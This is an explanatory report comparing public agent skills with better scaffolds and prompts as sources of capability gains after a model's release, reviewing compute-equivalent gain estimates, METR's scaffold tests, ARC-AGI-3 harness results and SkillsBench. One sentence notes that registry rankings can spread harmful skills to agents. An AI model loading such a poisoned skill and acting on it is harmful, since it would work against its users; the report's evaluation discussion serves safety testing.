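# Public agent skills compared with better scaffolds as sources of capability gains after a model's release

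## What are agent skills, scaffolds and post-release uplift?

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts and reference documents, that an AI agent opens when a task calls for it. The AI company Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and other makers of agent software adopted it within about two months. People have since uploaded very large numbers of skills for anyone to download. Skills let people change what an AI model can do after its release without changing the model itself. Better prompts and better scaffolds, the programs that surround a model and run it, are older ways to do the same. Researchers have estimated how much capability these older methods add, but it is less clear whether those estimates also cover public skills or whether skills need their own estimate.

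### Models, prompts, tools and scaffolds

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer sets during training and that stay the same afterwards unless somebody trains the model further. The model processes text as tokens, each a short word or part of a word, and can take account of only a limited number of them at once. That limit is the context window, and the text inside it at a given moment is the context. The model can draw only on its weights and its context.

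Suppose an employee has to enter sixty scanned receipts in their firm's monthly expenses workbook. The firm requires amounts in euros, converted at the exchange rate on the day of purchase. Client lunches take cost code 4410, team lunches take 4425, and any claim above 500 euros needs a manager's initials in column H. These rules are in a document on the firm's server and are not published anywhere.

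A prompt is the text a person gives the model to work from. If the employee types only "put these receipts in the workbook", the model can produce tidy rows with cost codes that don't exist in the firm's books. Pasting the rules into the prompt would fix the codes, but the employee would have to paste them again next month, and the model still could not open the workbook, because it can only write text. To do that it needs a tool, which is a function that the model requests by writing a call in a set format and that ordinary software then runs. Common tools read files, write cells, run code and search the web. The software returns the result to the model's context as text.

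An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. To enter receipts in a workbook, for example, it reads a receipt, calls a tool to write a row, checks the result and moves to the next receipt until the job is done. The program that runs the loop is called the scaffold, or harness. Products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are usually called harnesses. The scaffold assembles the context before each step, carries out the tool calls, manages the files and contains the rules for when to stop. A builder can improve it a good deal without changing the model's weights, for example by having a second copy of the model check each row against its receipt, or by running the whole job three times and keeping the version whose totals agree.

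### What a skill contains

The format asks for very little. According to Agent Skills' *Specification*, the document that defines it, a skill is a folder with at least one file, SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description. The name can run to 64 characters and the description to 1,024, and the description should cover both what the skill does and when to use it. After that come the instructions, in any form the author likes. Three subfolders are optional: one for scripts, one for reference documents and one for assets such as templates. A skill for the expenses workbook could look like this:

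```
expense-sheet/
├── SKILL.md
├── references/cost-codes.md
├── scripts/check_totals.py
└── assets/monthly-template.xlsx
```

And its SKILL.md could read:

```
---
name: expense-sheet
description: Fills in the monthly expenses workbook to the
  firm's accounting rules. Use for receipts and claims.
---
1. Copy the template in assets. Never edit the original.
2. Enter one receipt per row, in euros, at that day's rate.
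3. Look up the cost code in references/cost-codes.md.
4. Run scripts/check_totals.py and correct the rows it lists.
```

Each part of this folder resembles something older. The numbered steps are a prompt, the script works as a tool, and the order of the steps is a small workflow like one a programmer might build into a scaffold. In *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026) use three conditions to distinguish skills from these. A skill is a separate package that people can revise without altering the weights or the harness's code. It enters the context only when the situation calls for it. It also records how to do something, rather than facts or a log of past events. By that test, a standing instruction to format every answer in the same way is a prompt, while a procedure for reworking one type of web component, loaded only when such code turns up, is a skill.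 A plain web-search function is a tool, but a bundle of that function and steps for handling a search timeout is a skill.

The distinction between a skill and a scaffold depends partly on where instructions are stored and when the agent loads them. The four expense steps would belong to the scaffold if a programmer wrote them into the agent's control loop, but they are a skill when they sit in a file that the agent opens on demand. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks with matching skills, puts more weight on the combination of properties that a skill has. Prompts work across models but are not modular, and tools are executable but contain no procedure, whereas a skill is modular and executable, contains a procedure, and works across models.

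The survey *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a skill needs a condition for when it applies, a policy to carry out, a condition for when it has finished and an interface through which an agent can call it. The public format does not require all four. A SKILL.md file is valid with just a name, a short description and a paragraph of general advice, and it need not state when the job is done.

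### How an agent loads a skill

Agents have limited context space, so they load skills in stages. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the post that introduced the format, calls this progressive disclosure.

When a session starts, the harness searches a few known places in the user's home directory and the current project for folders that contain a SKILL.md. It copies each skill's name and description into the context, usually into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's first message. This adds about 50 to 100 tokens per skill, according to Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, a guide for makers of agent software. At this point the context holds the system prompt, the list of names and descriptions, and the employee's request, while the four steps and the cost codes are still on disk.

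The model then matches the request to a skill in the list. According to the guide, most harnesses leave this to the model's judgment and do no keyword matching. The model may therefore never read a good skill if its description is vague. "Helps with PDFs" is the specification's example of a poor description. The user can also invoke a skill directly by typing its name as a command.

Once the model has picked expense-sheet, it opens SKILL.md with its usual file-reading tool (some harnesses provide a special one), and the body of the file enters the context. The format's maintainers recommend keeping the body under 5,000 tokens. Twenty skills of that size would take up to 100,000 tokens if the harness loaded them all in full. With staged loading, the context holds at most about 2,000 tokens of names and descriptions, plus the one file in use.

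Step 3 of the instructions points to the list of cost codes, so the model opens that file too, and its text enters the context. The model can run the script check_totals.py through a tool without loading its code, so only the output enters the context, perhaps a line saying that row 14 lacks a manager's initials. In Anthropic's example of a skill for PDF documents, the instructions for filling in forms are in a separate file, which the model opens only when it has a form to fill in. A Python script extracts the form's fields while both the script and the PDF stay outside the context. Running scripts this way saves space, and code gives the same result every time, which a model adding up a column token by token may not. Because an agent need not read a whole skill, an author can also put a practically unlimited amount of material in one.

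The text of SKILL.md stays in the context on later turns, but it can be lost in a long session. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, part of the manual for Claude Code, explains that when the context window fills, the harness replaces the older conversation with a summary. Claude Code then restores the skills used in the session, starting with the most recent, but only the first 5,000 tokens of each and 25,000 tokens in total, so older skills can drop out entirely. If the employee moves on from the receipts to a slide deck, a contract and half a dozen other jobs, the expense rules may be gone when a late receipt turns up, and the agent will have to open the skill again.

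### Origin and registries

The idea of storing procedures outside the model predates the 2025 skill format. Jiang and colleagues trace it to cognitive architectures of earlier decades and, among language-model agents, to Voyager, which played Minecraft and saved working solutions as reusable code. The 2025 format added a common file layout. Anthropic published its post on October 16, 2025, and released the format as an open standard on December 18.

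The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) noted a day later that the standard's homepage already listed OpenCode, Cursor, Amp, Letta, goose, GitHub and VS Code. OpenAI was missing, but by December 20 it had added skills to the Codex documentation. Agent Skills' *Client Showcase* now lists more than thirty products, including Google's Gemini CLI and agents from the data companies Databricks and Snowflake. A skill written for one of these agents will usually, but not always, load in another. For example, Claude Code accepts fields at the top of SKILL.md that are not in the standard, and Anthropic warns that a skill with those fields will fail to upload to its own claude.ai.

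Public registries grew up around the format. On skills.sh, run by the web-development company Vercel, a user can install a skill with a single command. The site's leaderboard, in Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*, ranks entries by number of installs and lists skills from Vercel, Anthropic and Microsoft alongside those from individual developers. ClawHub is the public hub for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026), a study of the skills on ClawHub, points out that search rankings, stars and download counts can spread harmful skills as well as useful ones. Many more skills are in ordinary code repositories. In *SkillCorpus*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) gathered their collection from a list of 62 sources.

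The public skill pool is everything that anyone can download from such places. Estimates of its size vary widely depending on who counts and how. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) reports more than 40,000 skills on ClawHub alone, while Li and colleagues put the total across sources at about two million.

Most skills an agent could download are irrelevant to its task, so experiments often use curated or self-generated skills instead. People choose or write curated skills to suit a given kind of task, while the model writes self-generated skills for itself before it starts. The difference matters when interpreting results. For example, the average gain of 16.6 percentage points that Li and colleagues report comes from curated skills.

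### Post-release uplift

Post-release uplift is the rise in what a released model can do when people use it with better prompts, tools, scaffolds and skills. It is the difference between two measurements of the same weights, one with the additions available on release day and one with those available at a later date. Gains from a new version of the model do not count, because its weights differ. If a model is released with a strong harness, its release-day score already includes part of the possible gain.

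The closest established term to post-release uplift is "post-training enhancement", from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). The paper covers five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning, which is a short further round of training. The term is broader than post-release uplift because fine-tuning changes the model's weights and developers can apply any of the five before release. To compare techniques that help on different tasks, the paper uses the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing power in training would have produced the same improvement.

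A model can get better while its weights stay the same, because the weights determine how it responds to a given context, and people control the context. Sometimes changing the context draws out an ability the model already has, which researchers call elicitation. Asking a model to reason step by step is the classic example. At other times the change supplies missing information. However the employee words a request, the model cannot know that team lunches go under 4425, but it can look that up in a file of cost codes. People can also take work away from the model, as the script does when it checks the totals, or use more computing power on each answer. Davidson and colleagues review one technique in which a second model rates a hundred candidate solutions and submits the best.

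The firm could instead fine-tune the model on its rules. Badhe and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is a poor fit for such material, because tools and office conventions change faster than anyone can retrain a model.

### Two positions on public skills

How much uplift to expect matters most to developers who test a model for dangerous abilities before release. They can leave a safety margin between the ability they measure and the level they judge dangerous, to allow for whatever people add later. Davidson and colleagues proposed such a margin for post-training enhancements. Whether public skills require a wider margin depends on what kind of thing they are.

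One position is that a skill, like a prompt or a scaffold, is text and code around the model, so the existing estimates apply to skills too. *Inside Claude Code Skills* (2025) examines the loading mechanism and concludes that skills are "injected instructions" in the main conversation, not separate processes or external tools. The Claude Code manual advises users to write a skill when they keep pasting the same procedure into the chat, which means many skills start as prompts. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of adding skills to Imprint's in-house agent, begins with the doubt "can we just use prompts and tools?" The writer later came to favor skills, but the first benefit listed is better use of the limited context window, which is already a scaffold's job to manage. Skills also fit the categories of Davidson and colleagues, with the instructions under prompting, the scripts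 under tools and the loading machinery under scaffolding. Their 2023 account even anticipated some of what looks new about skills, noting that enhancements are often specific to one domain, that they are cheap, and that a wide range of actors could make them.

The other position is that the public pool of skills is a separate source of uplift, even though each skill reaches the model as text. The pool gains new entries every day, so its effect can't be captured by a single comparison of scores with and without it, as a prompting technique's can. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skills on GitHub, describes a shift from isolated files towards shared and maintained components, much as happened with software libraries, although it finds checking and security still underdeveloped. Skills also come from many people, a good number of whom are not engineers. Anthropic's *Building agents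 with Skills* mentions product managers, analysts and domain experts who already write skills for their own workflows. These skills can be for tasks as narrow as one firm's workbook, which a general benchmark would not cover. A skill may also hold know-how that the model lacks. Li and colleagues start from the premise that models have broad abilities but lack the procedural knowledge a specialist starts the job with. If specialists write that knowledge down and share it, the uplift depends on how much of it they publish and how much of it is new to the model, and studies of scaffolds have measured neither.

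## How have the gains from better prompting and scaffolds been estimated?

In December 2023, nearly two years before Anthropic introduced the skill format, Davidson and colleagues estimated how much techniques added after training improve a model. They picked fourteen techniques from published papers and calculated the gains from the scores reported there, without running experiments of their own.

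Scores from different papers are hard to compare because researchers test language models on different benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. A rise of ten percentage points on a hard maths benchmark may reflect a much larger improvement than the same rise on a general-knowledge quiz, and some benchmarks don't use percentages at all. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted every gain into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Extra training compute improves models on a wide range of tasks, so it can serve as a rough common measure.

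### The compute-equivalent gain

The resulting unit is the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG. Calculating it takes four steps.

1. Take a model that used an amount C of training compute and measure its performance, p, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance of the same model with the enhancement, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
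4. Divide: CEG = C′ / C.

The definition assumes that developers use their compute efficiently, with a sensible balance between model size and the amount of training text.

Step 3 is difficult because nobody trains a model of exactly the right size to measure C′. Davidson and colleagues usually looked for a smaller model that, with the enhancement, outscored a larger model without it. If the larger model falls short of p*, C′ must exceed its training compute, so the ratio of the larger model's compute to the smaller's is a lower bound on the gain.

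Take Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Its builders started from an existing model, GPT-J, and fine-tuned it to call a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. Training the original model took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and no tools, took about 3.1 × 10²³. Toolformer scored higher than GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates, so for those tests

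CEG > (3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 21,

which Davidson and colleagues report as "over 20". The fine-tuning cost only about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the original training. On another group of question-answering benchmarks, Toolformer beat a model called OPT that had used about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which gives a CEG above 7. On translation it did not improve much despite having a translator to call, so the CEG there is about 1. One enhancement to one model can therefore be worth anything from nothing to twentyfold compute, depending on the test.

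The survey has such comparisons for all five kinds of enhancement. The last column of the table shows how much more computing each answer takes with the enhancement.

| Kind | Technique | Smaller model that won | Larger model that lost | Benchmark | CEG | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | GPT-J, 6.7 billion parameters | GPT-3, 175 billion | Facts, maths, dates | over 20 | unchanged |
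| Prompting | Chain of thought | PaLM, 62 billion | PaLM, 540 billion | Maths word problems | over 9 | up to 10× |
| Scaffolding | LATS agent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Short programming problems | over 10 | about 80× |
| Solution choice | A second model rates 100 attempts | GPT-3, 6 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | Maths word problems | over 26 | about 200× |
| Data | Fine-tuning on puzzles the model wrote | GPT-Neo, 125 million | GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | Coding puzzles | over 22 | unchanged |

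Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers by giving it a few worked examples to imitate. Google trained every version of its PaLM model on the same number of tokens, so training compute rises in proportion to size, and the 540-billion-parameter version used about 9 times as much as the 62-billion-parameter version.

Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) is a scaffold that treats a task as a tree of possible moves. The model proposes several next steps, tries them out (for instance, by running the code it has written), reflects on the failures and uses the results to decide which branch to explore next. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but common estimates are about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4,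 so the CEG is above 10. LATS also takes more compute to run. It generates five candidates at each of up to eight levels of the tree and calls the model twice for each candidate, for a total of up to 80 calls where a plain prompt needs one.

Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute would be needed to match the gain from each technique. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a 5-fold increase in training compute, and many to more than a 20-fold increase. In a summary for the research group Epoch AI, they put the typical range at 5 to 30 times on the relevant benchmarks, with one-time costs below 10% of the original training cost and often below 0.1%.

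### Why a large gain can mislead

Selective testing and reporting push these figures upward, even though each is stated as "over" some number. Papers that introduce a technique tend to test it where it does well. They are also more likely to include a comparison with a bigger model when it favors the technique, and CEG can't be calculated without that comparison. So "over 20" is a lower bound for one benchmark and weak evidence of the gain on a typical task.

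The figures also depend on how good the larger model is. PaLM's largest version was trained on too little text for its size, so it was weaker than its compute should have made it and easier to beat. To check this, Davidson and colleagues recalculated the gain from chain of thought using a later family of models, at 52 and 175 billion parameters. On seven of eight datasets the CEG was between 1.2 and 2, compared with nine in the PaLM calculation. On the eighth, a set of algebra questions, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, and the method returned a meaningless 0.05, although chain of thought had raised the larger model's score by more than ten points. The new datasets were also less mathematical, which explains part of the drop, but both calculations are reasonable.

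A high CEG can also mean that extra training compute barely improves performance on the task. The extreme case is Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers. The 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on a hard maths benchmark, which implies a CEG above 67. Davidson and colleagues also fitted a curve to PaLM's scores and extrapolated from it, which gave a CEG of 1.2 million for fine-tuning plus majority voting (submitting the most common of many answers). They thought some of these estimates were implausible and attributed this to the fitted curve.

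The unit is often meaningless for agents. A bare language model can't browse the web or run an experiment no matter how much it is trained, so C′ doesn't exist. This is why the survey describes many agents, including one that planned and ran chemistry experiments with laboratory robots, without giving figures for them. HumanEval was an exception because a model can write a short program without a scaffold.

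Most of the gains are also narrow. A calculator helps with arithmetic, and a verifier for maths solutions helps with maths. But Davidson and colleagues expected that people could use many of these techniques in other fields, for instance by training a verifier on instructions for biology experiments.

Researchers know least about how enhancements work in combination. If gains multiplied, a few techniques with tenfold gains would soon produce implausibly large totals, so Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns. But few papers reported results for techniques both separately and together. The paper on AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, was one that came close. Its developers added six techniques one after another to a model with a billion parameters. The share of problems solved went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%, falling slightly after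 three of the six additions.

### Turning single gains into a yearly rate

Developers who want a safety margin to cover later additions need to know how fast gains accumulate after release, which the survey does not estimate. Lifland, Becker and Campos attempted an estimate in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), as part of risk-assessment work for SaferAI, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. They wanted to know how much more capable a model with public or stolen weights would be after some years if the model stayed the same while the techniques around it improved.

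"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (2023) lists nineteen techniques published between May 2020 and October 2023. It estimates a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) for each, meaning how many times more training compute would give the same improvement, and then adjusts the figures twice. The first adjustment lowers the CEG of techniques that help with only some kinds of task. The paper sorts benchmarks into groups such as maths, coding and question answering, and counts a technique that helps in only one of the five most important groups at about a fifth of its value. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that can use a web browser, has a CEG of 20 for question answering. Because WebGPT also helped a little elsewhere, the paper multiplies this by two-fifths, giving 8 for an "average task".

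The other adjustment was for overlap, since the gains from two techniques that do similar work don't fully multiply. They raised the smaller gain to a power between 0 and 1, called its composability. At 0 the technique adds nothing to what is already there, and at 1 the gains multiply in full. For tools, the total started at 8, the gain from WebGPT. A technique for retrieving similar text from a database, with a gain of 2 by itself, had a composability of 0.2, which brought the total to 8 × 2^0.2, or about 9. Toolformer, with a gain of 7, had a composability of 0.3, which brought it to 9 × 7^0.3, or about 16. Multiplying the three gains in full would have given 112.

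They then combined the totals for the five kinds of enhancement in the same spirit, from the largest (C₀) to the smallest (C₄):

total CEG = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴), with M = 0.6.

The total gain, expressed as an equivalent increase in training compute, grew about tenfold a year when plotted against the dates of the techniques. By this estimate, a year of outside work on a fixed model improves it as much as ten times the training compute would.

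The constant M is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. The last totals in the document are 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. From these, the formula gives roughly 1,200 with M at 0.3, 45,000 with M at 0.6 and 2.4 million with M at 0.8. Lifland and colleagues thought all of these values defensible, and reported growth of between 0.6 and 1.6 orders of magnitude a year, or about fourfold to fortyfold.

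They published the document as background for experiments they hoped to run, and asked readers not to take the rate too seriously. Many of the inputs were quick guesses, and the "average task" is not properly defined. Later techniques in the list also used more computing power per answer, so part of the trend comes from extra computation at run time. They had surely also missed some useful techniques, or found no way to quantify them. They expected these errors to roughly cancel out, but had no data to show that they do. The document also contains mistakes. For example, the running total for data enhancements jumps from 30 to 134 at a technique with a composability of zero, which should have left it at 30.

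They also doubted that the trend could continue for any one model. They wrote that it would be practically impossible to find enhancements that made GPT-2 (a small model from 2019) as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, so there must be a ceiling, which will vary by task. In the one direct test of combining enhancements that they found, however, the gains multiplied. On a benchmark of questions that require several searches, an agent method called ReAct was equivalent to about a 4-fold increase in compute and LATS to about a 400-fold increase, while the two together were equivalent to about a 1,850-fold increase, slightly more than the product. But the conversion from scores to compute on that benchmark is based on just two models, and Davidson and colleagues had already called the 400 very uncertain.

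Lifland and colleagues ended up less confident in the unit of measurement they had used. They recommended that future work hold the model fixed, test combinations of techniques, and track raw scores on benchmarks that matter for risk.

### What happened when METR improved its own scaffold

A week later METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an experiment of that kind. It assembled 195 tasks that it had not used while building its agents, including small programming jobs, server repairs, research questions and estimation puzzles. It then ran GPT-4 on them in four scaffolds, which roughly traced METR's own progress over the previous year.

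The basic scaffold had a short prompt and two tools, for running shell commands and Python code. The next one used OpenAI's chat format and built-in tool calling. A third added web browsing, file editing, image viewing and aids for structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions, picked the best. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point scores had levelled off.

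METR also varied the model. With the basic scaffold, the version of GPT-4 from before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions passed 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 release passed 30%. The most elaborate scaffold raised that release's score to 38%, but METR did not find the increase statistically significant. The margins of error on the 30% and 38% scores were about six points either way.

OpenAI's training, which changed the weights, accounts for the jump from 5% to 30%. The next eight points came from a year of scaffold work around fixed weights, so only they count as post-release uplift. They amount to about one in nine of the tasks that the basic agent had failed. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

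The eight-point estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because METR chose tasks partly because it expected agents like these to show some signal on them, and for some groups of tasks it first checked that a stronger model could solve at least one. Choosing tasks this way tends to widen the differences between agents. The estimate could be too low because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface and left out several obvious techniques. The tasks also had little to do with dangerous abilities, where OpenAI may have done less tuning and more easy gains may remain.

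METR also tested two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and an implementation of ReAct, on the same tasks. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. Using AutoGPT as the baseline would therefore have produced a larger estimate of the gains from better scaffolds.

### Commercial harnesses against simple ones

By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had each put a great deal of work into a harness for their own models, and many people assumed that METR's simpler scaffolds understated what those models could do. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested that assumption. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for the task.

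METR usually uses the ReAct and Triframe scaffolds. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions and more copies rate the proposals. Codex is close to ReAct but has a better file editor. Claude Code is also a loop, but its main agent can start helper agents to search code or plan. Both products have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list.

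METR compared runs of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with earlier runs of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. It judged the differences by bootstrapping, which means resampling the results at random many times and recalculating the time horizon each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so neither had a clear advantage. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it may have done worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

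METR looked for ways its test might have been unfair to the commercial harnesses. Raising Claude Code's token allowance from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result. Some problems came from a mismatch between harness and test, since people mostly use these products interactively and check in as the work goes along, while METR's tasks run unattended. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do further work, although there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a four-step plan and submitted a poor solution instead of starting again. METR also acknowledged that a version of GPT-5 tuned for Codex might do better there, but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon.

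The test shows that, on these tasks, a sophisticated harness added little to a simple one that worked well. METR had found much the same in less formal checks with three other models. Every run used a scaffold, so the result does not mean that scaffolds add nothing. In METR's preliminary runs, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe, and METR used the better scaffold for each model as its baseline.

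The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested frontier models for the British government since November 2023, got a more positive result on cybersecurity. According to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the trade association techUK, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that better scaffolding, through better access to tools, consistently improves scores on its cyber evaluations. The summary doesn't give the size of the effect.

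### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

The largest recent difference between harnesses comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based puzzle games. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve every game, and the score also depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with a typical person. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published scores for OpenAI's newest model on two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

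ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, which makes it suitable for comparing them. With this harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that the agent can keep using its earlier work.

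The headline figures, 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, come from different settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize also published results for both harnesses at every setting, along with the cost of each run, so readers can compare the harnesses at the same setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
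|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 pp |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 pp |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 pp |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 pp |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 pp |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 pp |

Changing the harness raised scores by 36 to 81 percentage points with the same model weights. The better harness was also cheaper at every setting, whereas LATS used 80 times as much compute to achieve its gains. With the Provider Adapter, scores are so close to 100% that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between settings or measure further improvement.

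GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model than Astra, had also improved this way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and compacting the conversation tripled its scores. OpenAI was measuring its own product, but ARC Prize's figures for Astra also show a gain.

Harness effects this large make it easy to misread progress between models. News reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW made the same mistake in its launch coverage and corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7%. The new model's gain on that harness is still very large, but much smaller than the headlines suggested.

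The change of harness made a large difference here and almost none in METR's test, most likely because the starting points differed. METR compared pairs of scaffolds that both suited long tasks, whereas ARC Prize's minimal harness discards the model's hidden reasoning between requests. In a game of discovery, that reasoning may contain most of what the agent has worked out so far. The Provider Adapter returns what the model had already produced and supplies no outside knowledge of the games, so the gain is elicitation in the terms used earlier. The 36-point difference can equally be described as a gain from the Provider Adapter or a loss from the minimal harness. Little of it is uplift that arrived after release, because OpenAI's features were available when Astra came out.

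### One technique, one benchmark, one date

Each measured figure is the difference between two set-ups on one test at one time, and it can change a great deal if any of these is different. The figure for chain of thought fell from 9 to below 2 with a different family of models. None of the studies followed one model for several years while people outside the study improved the tools around it. METR's eight points come closest because they reflect a year of scaffold work on fixed weights, but one team did that work, on 195 tasks. Lifland and colleagues could estimate a yearly rate only by using guessed exponents to combine separate measurements of different models.

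The gain from a single skill could easily be estimated in the same way, by running a model on a benchmark with and without the skill and reporting the difference. Estimating the gain from the whole public pool of skills is harder, because the methods for adding up gains deliberately give less weight to narrow ones. Under the rule that Lifland and colleagues used, a technique that helps with one in five kinds of task counts for a fifth of its value. A skill that helps only with one firm's expenses workbook would count for almost nothing, and so would each of thousands of similar skills, even if every one of them turned a failure into a success for the people who needed it.

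The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is also undefined for a skill that contains a firm's private cost codes. Training on public text would never teach a model those codes, so no amount of training compute C′ would bring the model to the enhanced score without the skill. Pass rates still work in this case, which is one reason to measure skills by comparing pass rates on tasks with and without them.

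## How much do skills help when agents are handed them, and when they must find them?

How much a skill adds to the pass rate depends heavily on how the agent gets it. In some experiments, the agent starts with curated skills in its folder. In others, it must search tens of thousands of public skills for something useful, as it would for a user who hasn't picked any.

### Suitable skills in the agent's folder

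SkillsBench is the largest experiment in which agents are handed skills. Li and colleagues collected 400 candidate tasks from 142 contributors and kept 87, across eight domains that include natural science, finance, office work and cybersecurity. In one task, the agent has to use hedge funds' filings with the US securities regulator to work out what the funds have been doing. A human specialist would need an estimated one to four hours for 53 of the tasks and more than four hours for another 28.

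Every task runs in a container, an isolated copy of a computer system with fixed files and software. When the agent finishes, a test script checks its output, and the agent passes only if every check succeeds. In runs with skills, the container also holds a folder of skills that suit the task, usually one to three. The task instructions never mention them, so the agent has to pick them out itself.

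Li and colleagues tested 18 model-harness pairs. Each pair attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them, a gain of 16.6 percentage points (pp). All 18 pairs improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 pp. The table shows six of them.

| Harness and model | Without skills | With skills | Gain | Normalized gain |
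|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 pp | 32.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 pp | 37.0% |
| OpenHands, GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 pp | 38.1% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 pp | 15.5% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax M3 | 29.7% | 53.0% | 23.3 pp | 33.2% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 pp | 4.9% |
| Average of all 18 pairs | 33.9% | 50.5% | 16.6 pp | 25.5% |

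The normalized gain in the last column adjusts for how much room an agent had to improve. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 46.8% of its runs without skills, 53.2 points short of a perfect score. Skills added 19.7 points, closing 37% of that gap. MiniMax M3 gained more points but started 70.3 points short, so its normalized gain is lower. Normalized gain is a net measure, because skills also turned some passes into failures.

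Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's gain, the smallest in the table, may be partly chance. Each pair has 261 runs per condition, so the margin of error on both of the model's pass rates is four to five points either way.

Agents often ignored the skills in their folder. Across all 18 pairs, agents opened at least one of the task's skills in about 73% of the runs that offered any. GPT-5.5 in Codex did so in 99% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 46%. The average gain of 16.6 points therefore includes many runs in which the agent never read a skill.

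The gain is also concentrated in a few tasks. The pass rate rose by an average of 67 points on the ten tasks that improved most, and these account for 7.7 points of the 16.6-point overall gain. The largest increase, from 1.9% to 94.4%, was on a programming task about caching requests to a language model.

Scores fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. The two biggest drops, of 7.4 points each, were on an exam-scheduling task and one that uses Suricata, a network-monitoring program. Each task had 54 runs per condition, so 7.4 points is a net loss of four runs, and some of the smaller drops amount to a single run. Chance may explain a good part of these drops.

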